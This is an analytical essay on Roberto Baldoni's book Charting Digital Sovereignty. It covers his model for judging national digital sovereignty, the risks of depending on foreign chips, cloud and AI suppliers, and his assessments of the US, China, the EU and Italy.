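# Roberto Baldoni's Charting Digital Sovereignty and its argument about technological dependence

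## The book and its model for assessing a country's digital sovereignty

*Charting Digital Sovereignty: A Survival Playbook* is a 2024 book by Roberto Baldoni, an Italian computer scientist who became a senior security official in his country. Digital sovereignty broadly means control over data, networks and the technology behind them, but politicians, companies and scholars disagree on exactly what the term means. Baldoni treats it narrowly, as a matter of national security, and writes for people in government. The book lists threats, proposes a design for the offices that should deal with them, and gives a method for judging how well a country copes.

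### Baldoni's career and the two books

Baldoni became a full professor of computer science at Sapienza University of Rome in 2002. He worked on distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, and particularly on making them dependable and secure, according to *Roberto Baldoni's home page*. He went on leave in December 2017, when Prime Minister Paolo Gentiloni made him deputy director general for cybersecurity at the DIS, the department that coordinates Italy's intelligence services. There he chaired the inter-ministerial body that handles national cyber crises. In 2019 he designed the "national security perimeter", a law that requires operators of vital digital systems to meet security requirements and report incidents within one or six hours. According to his own career record, *positions after 2017*, he also chaired the group that drafted the 2021 law creating the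 National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). Prime Minister Mario Draghi appointed him the agency's first director general in August 2021.

Baldoni resigned as the agency's director on 6 March 2023, la Repubblica reported three days later. Unnamed ministers told the newspaper that he had disagreed about the agency's strategic direction with Alfredo Mantovano, the undersecretary who oversaw it for Giorgia Meloni's government. On 9 March the Consiglio dei ministri (2023), the Italian cabinet, named the prefect Bruno Frattasi to succeed Baldoni.

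The book came out eleven months afterwards, but Baldoni had not left the agency. *Sovranità digitale* (2024), a press release from the Provincia autonoma di Trento about a talk on the book, still described him as a central director of ACN on 25 May 2024, and a paper he published in early 2025 lists an ACN affiliation and e-mail address. He therefore probably wrote the book as a serving official, which is relevant to his assessment of Italy because he had helped to draft several of the laws he discusses. By October 2025 he had become senior adviser on technology and cybersecurity policy to Italy's ambassador in Washington, according to the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy (2025) at Purdue University, which appointed him to the board of one of its projects.

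Baldoni self-published *Charting Digital Sovereignty: How to Assess and to Improve the Level of Digital Sovereignty of a Country* through Amazon in February 2024. Il Mulino published his shorter Italian book, *Sovranità digitale*, in April 2025. It is 176 pages long (Scaringella, 2025) and, according to its subtitle, explains the concept and the main threats to national cyberspace.

Readers without a copy of the 2024 book can follow it through two texts. *Recensione di Roberto Baldoni, Charting digital sovereignty* (2023), a review by the scholar Mauro Santaniello, goes through the book part by part and describes the model in order. The journal issue is dated 2023, although the review appeared after the book. *Sovereignty in the digital era* (2025), a paper by Baldoni and a Sapienza colleague, Giuseppe Di Luna, repeats the central definition and cites the book for it.

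### From economics to geopolitics

The first part of the book is a short history that explains why Baldoni thinks digital technology has moved from economics into geopolitics. He argues that during globalisation, companies came to make digital products through long supply chains that linked geographically and politically distant places. Very large technology firms grew up in the United States and later in China, helped by public investment, friendly legislation and a market with almost no limits.

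In Santaniello's summary, Baldoni attributes the weakening of the Western democracies to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008, the isolationism of the first Trump administration and the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Meanwhile, China gained economic and technological power, Russia gained power through energy, and both began to challenge the international order openly. More powerful technologies were also spreading, including cloud computing, 5G networks, artificial intelligence and high-performance chips. Western governments, especially the American government, responded by rebuilding their supply chains and taking hostile measures against their rivals' leading companies.

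This history is compressed, and a reader could dispute several links in it. For instance, the 2008 crisis's effect on the politics of chips is far from obvious. But the argument needs only two facts, that critical products pass through many countries and that some of those countries are now rivals. Where both hold, a government that controls one stage of production can threaten to withhold access to it. Baldoni made much the same point in an interview with the Italian cybersecurity magazine Cybertrends (2026), saying that technological interdependence used to reduce conflict and that states now increasingly use it to apply pressure.

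Baldoni defines digital sovereignty as a government's right to manage its national cyberspace, including the wealth it generates, the protection of national networks and critical digital infrastructure, and the security of the data that citizens and businesses produce. Strategic autonomy is broader, and Baldoni and Di Luna define it as a nation's ability to steer its political decisions without undue influence from outside powers, including private ones. Damage to digital sovereignty reduces strategic autonomy. If a foreign company can switch off a service that a ministry needs, the company, or the government it answers to, gains some influence over decisions unrelated to computers. In the Cybertrends interview, Baldoni described the aim as being able to answer "yes", "no" or "like this" to a technology or a supplier without being open to blackmail.

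Baldoni attributes digital sovereignty to the state. Others apply the term more broadly. In the same issue of the magazine, a board member of Gaia-X, a European association that writes common rules for cloud and data services, defined it as the capacity of individuals, companies and states to decide how their own data are handled. Baldoni treats citizens mostly as producers of data and as people who ought to know the risks. His definition does not require a democratic government, so he can apply the same model to China and the United States.

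Baldoni's model assesses a country's capacity for digital sovereignty, which comes in degrees. A state's right to manage its own cyberspace would give an assessor nothing to measure, because every state has that right equally. The introduction to the Italian book, which Cybertrends printed in extract, defines "full" digital sovereignty as a nation's capacity to continuously inventory, protect, manage and exploit its data and digital infrastructure while keeping cyberspace open and global. This also requires secure technology, enough skilled and reliable workers, and a society fully aware of the dangers. Baldoni intends this ideal as a standard to measure countries against, and says none can achieve it, because no technology is completely secure and nobody can inventory all of a nation's data.

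### How the model works

In the book Baldoni divides digital sovereignty into four elements:

- legal and technical control over the data that citizens, public bodies and companies produce;
- technological capacity, together with a highly skilled workforce;
- awareness of cyber risks across society;
- the ability to build international alliances for problems too large for one country.

The list includes alliances, so a country can score well without being self-sufficient. It can buy technology abroad, provided it buys from the right places and has some influence there.

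Baldoni then describes the threats to a country's digital sovereignty. Besides the familiar cyberattacks, the technical threats include tampering with cloud servers or with 5G networks, which now run largely on software; the military use of artificial intelligence; and quantum computers, whose effects nobody can yet assess properly. The political and economic threats include disinformation, dependence on others along the supply chain, and foreign purchases of strategic companies. Governments can also use the bodies that set international technical standards for political ends, and a country can run short of skilled workers.

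That last item is a threat even without an enemy, and in 2026 Baldoni called it "the mother of all threats". He argues in the Cybertrends interview that a nation which trains too few specialists must either import them or hand control to machines. Importing them makes friendly countries compete for the same people and may give hostile companies a way into strategic firms. Handing over control makes machine errors more frequent, more damaging and harder to manage.

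Baldoni sorts threats in a two-by-two matrix, by whether they are visible or covert and whether they are persistent or not. Ransomware that locks a city's computers, for example, would be visible and usually short-lived, whereas a chronic lack of engineers is visible and lasts for decades. The sorting is useful in practice because a visible, sudden event more or less automatically prompts a response, while a covert, lasting one will go unanswered unless someone has the permanent job of looking for it.

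A decision scheme then describes how a government responds to these threats. The country's posture, meaning its economic, political and technological condition, determines which responses are available, so two governments that face an identical threat may have quite different options. If a foreign cloud provider becomes unreliable, for example, a country can move its records if it has providers of its own, but otherwise has to negotiate. The political authority chooses among the available responses, which take the form of policies, strategies, tactics or international collaborations.

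Baldoni proposes that fusion cells prepare those options. A fusion cell is a joint team of civilian and military authorities focused on one threat. It gathers information and produces policy options and short- and long-term actions. Santaniello lists seven cells. Six cover safe AI, cyber resilience and response, disinformation, supply chain security, workforce, and emerging and disruptive technologies, and the seventh coordinates the others. Together, the seven form one cell in a larger national security architecture in which the armed forces, intelligence services and police have a leading part.

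The design resembles the National Cybersecurity Cell, which ACN launched under Baldoni to bring together the cyber units of the defence ministry, the interior ministry and the secret services. The book extends that arrangement from cyberattacks to the other threats it lists. Foreign acquisitions and the politics of technical standards have no cell of their own, and presumably fall to the supply chain security cell.

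An invented example, not taken from the book, shows how the parts connect. Suppose a foreign intelligence service spends two years running several thousand false accounts in a European country to turn the public against a planned telecom contract. In the matrix, the campaign is covert because the accounts pose as local citizens, and persistent because it never stops. No alarm goes off on any particular day, so the disinformation cell has to find the campaign through routine work. Analysts compare when the accounts post and what they repeat, while intelligence officers look for the sponsor. Because the target is a telecom contract, the coordination cell brings in the supply chain team, which may know who would gain if the contract failed.

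The disinformation cell writes up the options. In the short term, the government could name the sponsor publicly or ask the platforms to remove the accounts. Over several years, it could pay for media education in schools. The country's posture limits these options. Because it owns no large social platform, it can ask for removals or go to court, but it cannot remove the accounts itself. It has close allies, two of which have seen the same accounts. The prime minister decides to name the sponsor jointly with those allies and to let the contract go ahead on its merits. The campaign is then no longer covert, and if it continues, it moves to a different box in the matrix, where public rebuttal becomes possible.

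In this example, a team that includes soldiers and intelligence officers would be studying what people say to each other about a domestic political question, and some of the accounts it examined would belong to real citizens who dislike the contract. The matrix can classify the threat, but neither it nor the scheme can determine the limits on such a team, which have to come from law.

### Judging a country

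In the fourth part of the book, Baldoni turns the elements into four criteria for assessing a country. The first is how well the country governs its data by legal and technical means. The second is its ability to carry out digital sovereignty policies, including industrial policy and workforce training. The third is how well public bodies, companies and citizens understand cyber risk, and the fourth is whether the country can form international alliances. The criteria are qualitative, so the result is a reasoned description under each one. Baldoni fills in this scorecard for the United States, China, the European Union and Italy, and adds the conditions that could strengthen or weaken each of them in the near future.

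A scorecard of this kind requires an assessor to examine the same four areas in every country, including the unglamorous ones. A government proud of its technology companies is still judged on small firms that ignore basic precautions. Separate scores also show where a country is strong or weak, which a single average would hide, and this is probably the most useful part for a minister deciding where to spend money.

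The model cannot rank countries because its four criteria do not specify how far strong alliances make up for weak control of data. Two careful assessors could therefore agree on every fact about a country and still disagree about whether it is more sovereign than its neighbour. A more basic limit is that the criteria restate the elements of Baldoni's definition, so a country scores well by having the things he says digital sovereignty consists of. Finding out whether such countries actually suffer less from attacks or foreign pressure would require evidence about outcomes.

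A country's position can also change without any action of its own, so any scorecard needs a date. Santaniello notes that digital sovereignty is relational, because a state's capacities and the threats it faces both depend on what other states do. If a foreign government bans the export of a chip, every country that relied on it becomes weaker, even though its own laws and engineers are the same.

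Baldoni has since moved some way towards measurement. When Cybertrends asked whether digital sovereignty can be measured objectively, he replied that no "single index" exists but that one can build a set of indicators. He grouped these under four headings that differ slightly from the four criteria in his 2024 book. Resilience now has its own heading, and public awareness no longer has one. Technological, industrial and workforce capacity includes a country's presence in critical supply chains, at home or through reliable allies, and the number of science and engineering graduates compared with domestic need. Regulatory capacity includes the power to impose conditions on foreign suppliers. Resilience covers the protection of critical infrastructure and the average time taken to detect and respond to incidents. Bargaining power is shown by a country's role in international agreements and standards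 bodies.

Some of the indicators, such as the number of graduates and response times, can be measured. An assessor could use them to tell whether a country had improved since the last report, which would be hard to do with a verbal judgement. Bargaining power is still a matter of opinion, and so is the reliability of an ally, which the supply chain indicator partly depends on.

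## Why dependence on foreign chips, cloud and AI weakens a state

Baldoni counts allies and supply chains towards a country's score because of an argument about dependence that he and Di Luna set out in a 2025 paper in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. They took their list of essential technologies from Baldoni's book, which also covers many of the same threats. They divide the threats into those that make a technology unreliable and those that stop its supply.

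A modern state relies on a small number of technologies to store, move and process its data. It cannot run its economy or defend itself without them, so it needs continuous access to dependable versions of each. Private companies supply nearly all of them, and a few very large firms, mostly American or Chinese, dominate the markets. Baldoni and Di Luna argue that no public body could afford to build a large cloud or AI infrastructure alone, and point out that even the US Army buys cloud services from commercial firms. They conclude that anyone who can cut off or corrupt these technologies gains influence over the state, which loses some of its strategic autonomy.

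The final step holds only if a cut-off would hurt the customer more than the supplier and the customer could not soon find a replacement. Otherwise the threat is unlikely to work, because a supplier that cuts off a customer loses revenue and gives every other customer a reason to look elsewhere. Baldoni and Di Luna do not discuss what the supplier would lose, although their examples give some idea of it.

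### Who supplies the critical capabilities

Baldoni and Di Luna call a technological capability critical when a country's economic stability and national security depend on it. Such a capability usually requires complex physical infrastructure, advanced software and workers whose knowledge takes years to acquire, so a country that lacks it cannot build it quickly. Their table of leading companies covers the ten capabilities that the book treats as the minimum for digital sovereignty today.

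| Capability | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm | Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics | HiSilicon, Unisoc |
| Chip manufacturing | Intel, Micron, GlobalFoundries | STMicroelectronics, Infineon | SMIC, YMTC |
| Chip packaging | Amkor | No relevant company | JCET, TFME |
| Satellite networks | Starlink, Viasat | Eutelsat | In development |
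| Internet network equipment | Cisco, Juniper | Nokia | Huawei, ZTE |
| Cellular network equipment | No relevant company | Nokia, Ericsson | Huawei, ZTE |
| Operating systems | Microsoft, Apple, Google | No relevant company | Huawei |
| Cloud | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle | OVHcloud, T-Systems, Aruba, City Network, Atos | Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, JD Cloud |
| AI | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla | Nokia, SAP, Mistral, Siemens | Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime |
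| Cybersecurity | Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Microsoft | Bitdefender, ESET, F-Secure, Avast | Qihoo 360, Venustech, NSFOCUS, Hillstone, DBAPP |

The European Union has no relevant company in chip packaging or operating systems, and the United States has none in cellular network equipment. Baldoni and Di Luna think the equipment gap slowed US progress in 5G. The US government responded by promoting Open RAN, a set of open interfaces that lets other companies, including the big cloud providers, supply parts of a mobile network.

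The table overstates Europe's position in some of the filled cells, because its chip designers concentrate on cars, sensors and other niches, and its cloud companies are regional. The empty cell for operating systems is less serious than it looks, because anyone can use and modify Linux, an open-source system that already runs many phones and servers. The table also leaves out companies further up the supply chain that give Europe some leverage, such as the Dutch firm ASML, whose machines almost every major chipmaker needs.

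The table compares only three economies, so it also omits Taiwan's TSMC, the most important chipmaker. TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design, and Baldoni and Di Luna put its share of that market at about 62%. By the second quarter of 2026, its share had reached 72.5%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9%, and China's SMIC third with 5.4%.

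The cloud market is less concentrated, but American companies lead it by a wide margin. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, had 4%, and SAP, the only European company on the list, had about 1%. Within Europe, American providers hold 70% of the market, while the share of European providers has fallen from 29% in 2017 to 15%, according to ITPro's *US companies dominate the European cloud market*. European providers roughly tripled their local revenues over that period, but the market grew sixfold.

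### Threats to dependability

Baldoni and Di Luna call a capability dependable when the product works reliably, the people behind it are honest and the companies in its supply chain are trustworthy. They illustrate the first condition with the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. Attackers corrupted the company's software updates, which thousands of organisations then installed. Israel's sabotage of Hezbollah's pagers in 2024 broke both of the first two conditions. Baldoni and Di Luna say the attackers replaced the pagers' original firmware, while people inside a supplier made it possible to hide explosives in the devices.

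Their third example is Costa Rica, where the Conti group's ransomware halted essential government functions for months in 2022. They blame the country's weak security and count outdated technology as a failure of dependability. The attack shows how much a state loses when its systems stop, but it is weak evidence about the risk of foreign suppliers, because a government with purely domestic software and equally poor defences would have been just as exposed. SolarWinds is also an awkward example, because it was a domestic supplier to many of its victims, so buying from a trusted country would not have protected them.

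### Threats to access

A state can lose access to foreign technology even when the product itself has no flaws. Storms in Texas and drought in Taiwan reduced chip production and worsened a recent shortage. Baldoni and Di Luna are more concerned with deliberate interruptions, above all the American restrictions on advanced AI chips for China. The restrictions also apply to foreign manufacturers, so TSMC is not allowed to supply Chinese companies with its most advanced chips.

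The United States tightened its rules on chip exports to China in several rounds from 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, with a 25% payment going to the United States, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) by the law firm Covington. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) listed the conditions in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*. Officials decide case by case, and the exporter must show, among other things, that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Chinese buyers can therefore obtain chips that Washington used to withhold, but they cannot count on continuous access, because each sale depends on sufficient supply and official approval.

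China has a similar hold over gallium and germanium, which are used to make semiconductors. Baldoni and Di Luna say it controls about 80% of the world's gallium supply and 62% of its germanium. The gallium figure is too low. China produces 99% of primary gallium, according to *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, an analysis by Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US* cites a consultancy's estimate that China produces nearly 60% of refined germanium.

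Beijing began requiring export licences for both materials in 2023. On 3 December 2024, it banned their export to the United States, one day after Washington announced new chip controls, as CSET notes in its translation of *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in place, Global Times reported in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

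Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole found that China's exports of unwrought gallium to all countries fell by 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by the spring of 2026, even after the suspension, while the price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram. They consider several explanations, including a backlog of licence applications and a wish to keep bargaining power. A government that issues export licences can restrict supply without announcing it, which makes the restriction hard to prove or protest against.

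The economic damage is much smaller than the "collapse" that Baldoni and Di Luna say could result from losing a critical capability. The US Geological Survey estimated that a ban on both materials could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01 per cent of its annual output. Restrictions also encourage replacements. The Pentagon and other agencies have invested in new gallium plants, although Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole do not expect these to reach full capacity before mid-2027. China's advantage is therefore probably temporary, and it affects a few industries most, such as radar and missile defence.

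#### Starlink in Ukraine

Access can also depend on one person. Ukraine's armed forces relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk refused to provide coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said publicly that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to Fortune (2023). Baldoni and Di Luna treat this as an extreme case of lock-in and cite Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. The Ukrainians wrongly believed that coverage already reached Crimea, and Musk declined to switch it on, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Isaacson had first described Musk as cutting off existing coverage, but corrected his account soon after making it public in September 2023.

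Baldoni and Di Luna describe the refusal correctly, but refusing to extend a service is not the same as interrupting it. A better example is in a later report, Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Three people told Reuters that in 2022 Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. If they are right, a foreign businessman took a military capability away from an army during an offensive.

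Baldoni and Di Luna acknowledge that dependence on American companies also helped Ukraine a great deal. Microsoft, Google and Amazon protected its government data, and Starlink secured its communications. Ukraine had no comparable network of its own, so in practice it had to choose between a service that Musk could limit and a much worse one.

#### The CrowdStrike failure

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted banks, airports and shops around the world. Baldoni and Di Luna correctly attribute the disruption to CrowdStrike, but they wrongly describe it as an outage of Microsoft's cloud services. The update contained a data file that CrowdStrike's own software could not process, and this crashed Windows, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, too late for machines that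 had already received it. Mac and Linux machines were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

Baldoni and Di Luna may have treated the CrowdStrike failure and a separate Microsoft outage as one event. On 18 and 19 July 2024, Microsoft's Azure cloud failed in its Central US region for more than 14 hours, according to The Futurum Group's *Microsoft's Central US Azure Outage* (2024). Baldoni and Di Luna use the CrowdStrike case to argue for a wider choice of large providers, and confusing the two events would weaken that argument. A bank that divided its systems between Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, but ran CrowdStrike on Windows in both, could have lost its systems in both.

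### Trust, the CLOUD Act and encryption

Baldoni and Di Luna treat trust as a relation between a provider and a state. In their example, Microsoft is a trusted provider for the United States but an untrusted one for China, even though it may sell both the same software. They consider a provider trusted when its supply chain lies in like-minded countries, where they expect companies to follow similar security and safety standards. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a provider is trusted just by inspecting its product, because the answer also depends on politics and can change suddenly after an election or a war.

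Dependence on foreign cloud providers can also expose a state's data to foreign law. The American CLOUD Act lets US authorities, with a judicial order, request data that American providers hold, including foreigners' data stored abroad, such as a Milan hospital's data in a Milan data centre. Baldoni and Di Luna add that the authorities don't always have to notify the data owner's government. China's counterespionage law, revised in 2023, requires Chinese providers to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies. Baldoni and Di Luna want governments either to prevent such transfers or to agree on terms for them.

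The hospital can also encrypt its records before uploading them and keep the key, so that the provider has nothing readable to give to a court or a spy. Processing the records is harder, because ordinary software has to decrypt them first. Baldoni and Di Luna list several techniques for this, including homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that remain encrypted, and secure enclaves, which isolate the work inside a protected part of a chip. Homomorphic encryption is slow for many tasks, and secure enclaves require trust in the chip's manufacturer, which is often American as well. Still, a careful customer can greatly reduce the risk to confidentiality even when it does not trust its provider.

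Encryption can prevent a cloud provider from reading a hospital's records, but no mathematical technique can make the provider keep its servers running. If the service stops, the hospital cannot reach its records and its key is useless. Baldoni and Di Luna say only that this risk is "harder to mitigate", but their whole argument depends on it. If encryption solved both problems, a state could buy from any supplier and treat dependence as an engineering problem. Charting Digital Sovereignty gives the risk to availability as the reason the United States barred Huawei and ZTE from its networks in 2019, though American officials also warned about spying.

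Losing a foreign supplier does harm faster for some technologies than for others, a point the paper does not develop. Chips already in a data centre keep working after an export ban, so the buyer falls behind over several years. A stock of gallium might last for months. A supplier can shut off a cloud service or an AI model on its own servers within hours, but a model the user has downloaded keeps running. The speed of the harm may matter more than the supplier's market share when a minister decides what to protect first.

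### The remedies and their costs

Baldoni and Di Luna's basic remedy is to have several providers for each critical capability. Ideally, a country would be home to several global providers. Failing that, it should have at least one good regional provider with a trusted supply chain. Regional companies often need a global partner for their more advanced services, so the state also has to make sure the partner obeys its laws. All this requires expertise inside government. An agency without it cannot check what its suppliers are doing and, in Baldoni and Di Luna's view, becomes subordinate to them and their home governments.

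Developing new suppliers is expensive. Baldoni and Di Luna estimate that two American laws, the CHIPS and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, provide around $500 billion in public incentives to bring production back to the United States. That figure overstates the spending on digital technology because the second law is mainly about clean energy, but chip factories alone still cost tens of billions. The EU has committed much less money to chips. Competition authorities can help new companies enter the market by restraining the dominant ones, but this risks weakening a national champion abroad. China's campaign against its own technology giants cut their market value by more than $1 trillion.

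Governments can also screen takeovers to keep rivals from buying critical companies. In the United States, a committee called CFIUS reviews foreign investments. It ordered a Chinese company to sell StayNTouch, a maker of hotel management software, because of the guest data it handled. A government can also stop the takeover of a company based in another country. American objections stopped a Chinese purchase of the German chip-industry company Aixtron in 2016, and Beijing blocked the American company Qualcomm from buying the Dutch company NXP in 2018. Screening leaves start-ups with fewer potential buyers and investors.

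To protect software supply chains, Baldoni and Di Luna recommend a software bill of materials, a standard list of a program's components, their versions and their origins. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a ministry can use the list to find which of its systems contain that component. The measure is relatively cheap, but it would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because a supplier cannot list code it does not know about.

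Technical skills take the longest to develop. Baldoni and Di Luna cite an estimate of 3.5 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide in 2021, and report that by 2023 the United States had 65 applicants for every 100 digital vacancies, down from 85 in 2020. They think autocracies can direct students into technical subjects more easily than democracies, which have to rely on grants and publicity.

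### The limits of diversity

An invented calculation shows what a second provider can and cannot do. Suppose a government keeps a service running with two cloud companies, either of which could carry it alone. Each company is down 1% of the time, and their failures are independent. The chance that both are down at a given moment is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

With one company, the service would be unavailable for about 88 hours a year. With two, it is unavailable for about 53 minutes.

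Now suppose that both companies answer to the same foreign government, and that at any given moment there is a 0.5% chance that it has cut off both. The service then fails either because of the cut-off or, in the remaining 99.5% of cases, because both companies happen to be down:

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0051, or about 0.51%

The risk is now some fifty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the one government. Adding a third company from the same country would hardly change the result. If the second company instead answered to a different government, with its own independent 0.5% risk of a cut-off, each company would be unavailable about 1.5% of the time and both together about 0.02%. The 0.5% is made up, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real figure. A cut-off would also more likely be one long interruption than many short ones spread over the years, and a long one is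 worse for a hospital.

Diversity therefore helps only against failures that the providers do not share, and the kind needed depends on the failure. The Futurum Group notes that during the Azure outage, customers whose databases could accept changes in several regions stayed online without using a second provider. To withstand CrowdStrike's update, a customer needed some machines with different security software or a different operating system. Neither precaution would help if a government ordered an entire company to stop its service.

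Shared weaknesses can also lie far back in the supply chain. American imports of gallium rose in 2025 even though direct shipments from China almost ceased. The new suppliers included Germany, Japan and Slovakia, none of which produces primary gallium. Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole conclude that these countries were probably recycling scrap that originally came from China, which would mean that the United States still depended on a single source. Cloud services have the same problem. A ministry that uses an American provider and keeps a backup with a European one may find that both run on chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

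## What Baldoni says about Europe, Italy and artificial intelligence

In the last four chapters of *Charting Digital Sovereignty*, Baldoni judges the European Union and Italy against the United States and China, because those two countries have their own large companies in nearly every critical technology.

### The United States and China

According to Santaniello, Baldoni thinks the United States has the most advanced cybersecurity governance of any democracy. The federal government protects its own data and infrastructure well and leads many international coalitions, and American companies are good at producing secure technology. But the country lacks security specialists, and its small firms and local authorities pay too little attention to cyber risk. As evidence, Baldoni notes that American organisations suffer more ransomware attacks than those of any other country. That count is weak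 evidence by itself, because the United States has an unusually large number of rich targets.

China controls data and technology much more strictly. The government can censor and monitor internet traffic through its "Great Firewall", and over the past decade it has added demanding laws on data protection and cybersecurity. Industrial policy has helped Chinese companies dominate many markets. Since the early 2000s Beijing has also built alliances on internet policy, which it leads with Russia. Santaniello's summary mentions no Chinese weakness, although China's dependence on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips is an obvious one.

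The Chinese workforce seems to worry Baldoni most. According to the book, China produces five times as many graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the United States. In his interview with Cybertrends, he gave 2024 figures of 4 million for China and 750,000 for the United States, and added that a third of the American graduates were foreigners who would probably go home. The gap is much smaller relative to population. China produced about 2.8 STEM graduates per thousand inhabitants, and the United States about 2.2, or 1.5 without the foreign students. The totals still matter to a government that wants to staff a whole chip industry, but they are weak evidence of which political system trains engineers better.

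### The European Union

Baldoni describes the EU's digital sovereignty as a "juxtaposition" of its members' sovereignty. The 27 countries each have some technology, some skilled workers and a security service, but no authority can direct them as a whole.

Baldoni and Di Luna argue in their 2025 paper that no EU institution can quickly decide a supplier is too dangerous to use, because national security belongs to the member states. The Commission's power comes from the single market, so its main tool is regulation, which they think it sometimes overuses. Decisions that need consensus can take years. Strict competition rules and rivalry between members, they argue, also make it hard for European companies to grow to American or Chinese size. In their view, only the telecom equipment makers Nokia and Ericsson have become major global suppliers.

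The EU's treatment of Huawei is an example. In 2020 EU members agreed on a common "toolbox" of measures for securing 5G networks, which Baldoni praised in the Cybertrends interview as a geopolitical approach to a specific supply chain. The toolbox left national governments to decide about each supplier. The Commission reported that only ten of them had restricted or excluded high-risk suppliers by June 2023.

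"Juxtaposition" describes Europe's industry and security better than its law. The EU's data protection regulation applies in every member state and binds foreign companies that serve people there, so the EU acts as one on the legal half of Baldoni's data criterion. In the book, Baldoni credits the EU for this kind of work and for its initiatives on disinformation and workforce training. He has since become more critical. In the Cybertrends interview, he listed a regulatory power "often averse to innovation" among Europe's structural weaknesses, along with a shortage of venture capital and a lack of large technology platforms.

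He said there that the only way out is to implement the "Draghi Agenda" in full. He meant the 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, wrote for the Commission. This is too broad to guide a minister, because Draghi's programme covers most of the economy and would need €750–800 billion of extra investment a year. Baldoni doesn't say which parts should come first. He was more concrete in Politecnico di Milano's *Digital sovereignty*, a 2026 interview, where he called for data centres to train AI models, others to answer users' requests, and infrastructure for building new models and software agents. A government could act on that list, but would still have to decide how much to build and who would pay.

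The EU has moved in this direction. Its InvestAI initiative aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large AI data centres, according to CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*. In 2026 the Commission also presented a technological sovereignty package, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. The package combines a law on cloud and AI development, a second Chips Act and an open-source software strategy. Julia Tréhu of the German Marshall Fund called Europe's progress on cloud, chips and open source "small steps".

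A January 2026 proposal to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act deals more directly with the division of security among 27 states. It would create common rules for technology supply chains in critical sectors, including for the political risk of suppliers from certain countries. In *GovTech*, a report financed by Italy's foreign ministry, Savini and Staglianò say the proposal would also strengthen the EU's cybersecurity agency and limit members' freedom to add their own requirements. They advise Italy to defend the independence of its national agency, ACN, in the negotiations. Such advice helps explain why the division lasts, since a country with a respected agency has something to lose from integration even if it agrees that Europe is too fragmented.

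### Italy

Italy has no large company in the digital market, but Baldoni sees a strength in its dense network of successful small and medium-sized firms. He also points to partnerships between the state and business, and to two advanced laws: the national cybersecurity perimeter, which he designed, and the "golden power", which lets the government block or set conditions on takeovers of strategic companies.

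In 2021 Draghi's government used the golden power to stop a Chinese company from buying LPE, a manufacturer of chip-making equipment near Milan. The Dutch company ASM International bought LPE the following year. Baldoni considers this a good result because the technology stayed in a like-minded country. But vetoing a sale does not create an Italian buyer, so it does nothing about the lack of large companies.

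Baldoni told Cybertrends that the small firms remain vulnerable to attack, and few of them could afford to develop a cloud platform or a large AI model. But they keep technical skills in the country and can supply larger companies abroad.

#### What the 6.7% figure measures

Baldoni considers the shortage of skilled workers Italy's particular problem. The book puts the country's STEM graduates at 6.7%, against an EU average of 13%, but Santaniello does not say what these are percentages of. They cannot be percentages of all graduates, because *Livelli di istruzione e ritorni occupazionali* (2020), a report by Italy's statistics office, Istat, found that 24.6% of graduates aged 25 to 34 had a STEM degree.

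The book's figure is probably the share of all young adults who have such a degree. In 2018, 27.9% of Italians aged 25 to 34 were graduates, according to Istat's *Istruzione e formazione* (2025). If about a quarter of them had studied STEM subjects, the result is close to Baldoni's number:

0.279 × 0.246 ≈ 0.069, or 6.9%

The same calculation does not give the European figure of 13%. In 2024, 44.1% of young adults in the EU were graduates. If they chose STEM subjects as often as Italians did, about 10.8% of the age group would have a STEM degree. Italy is clearly behind, but perhaps by less than the book suggests.

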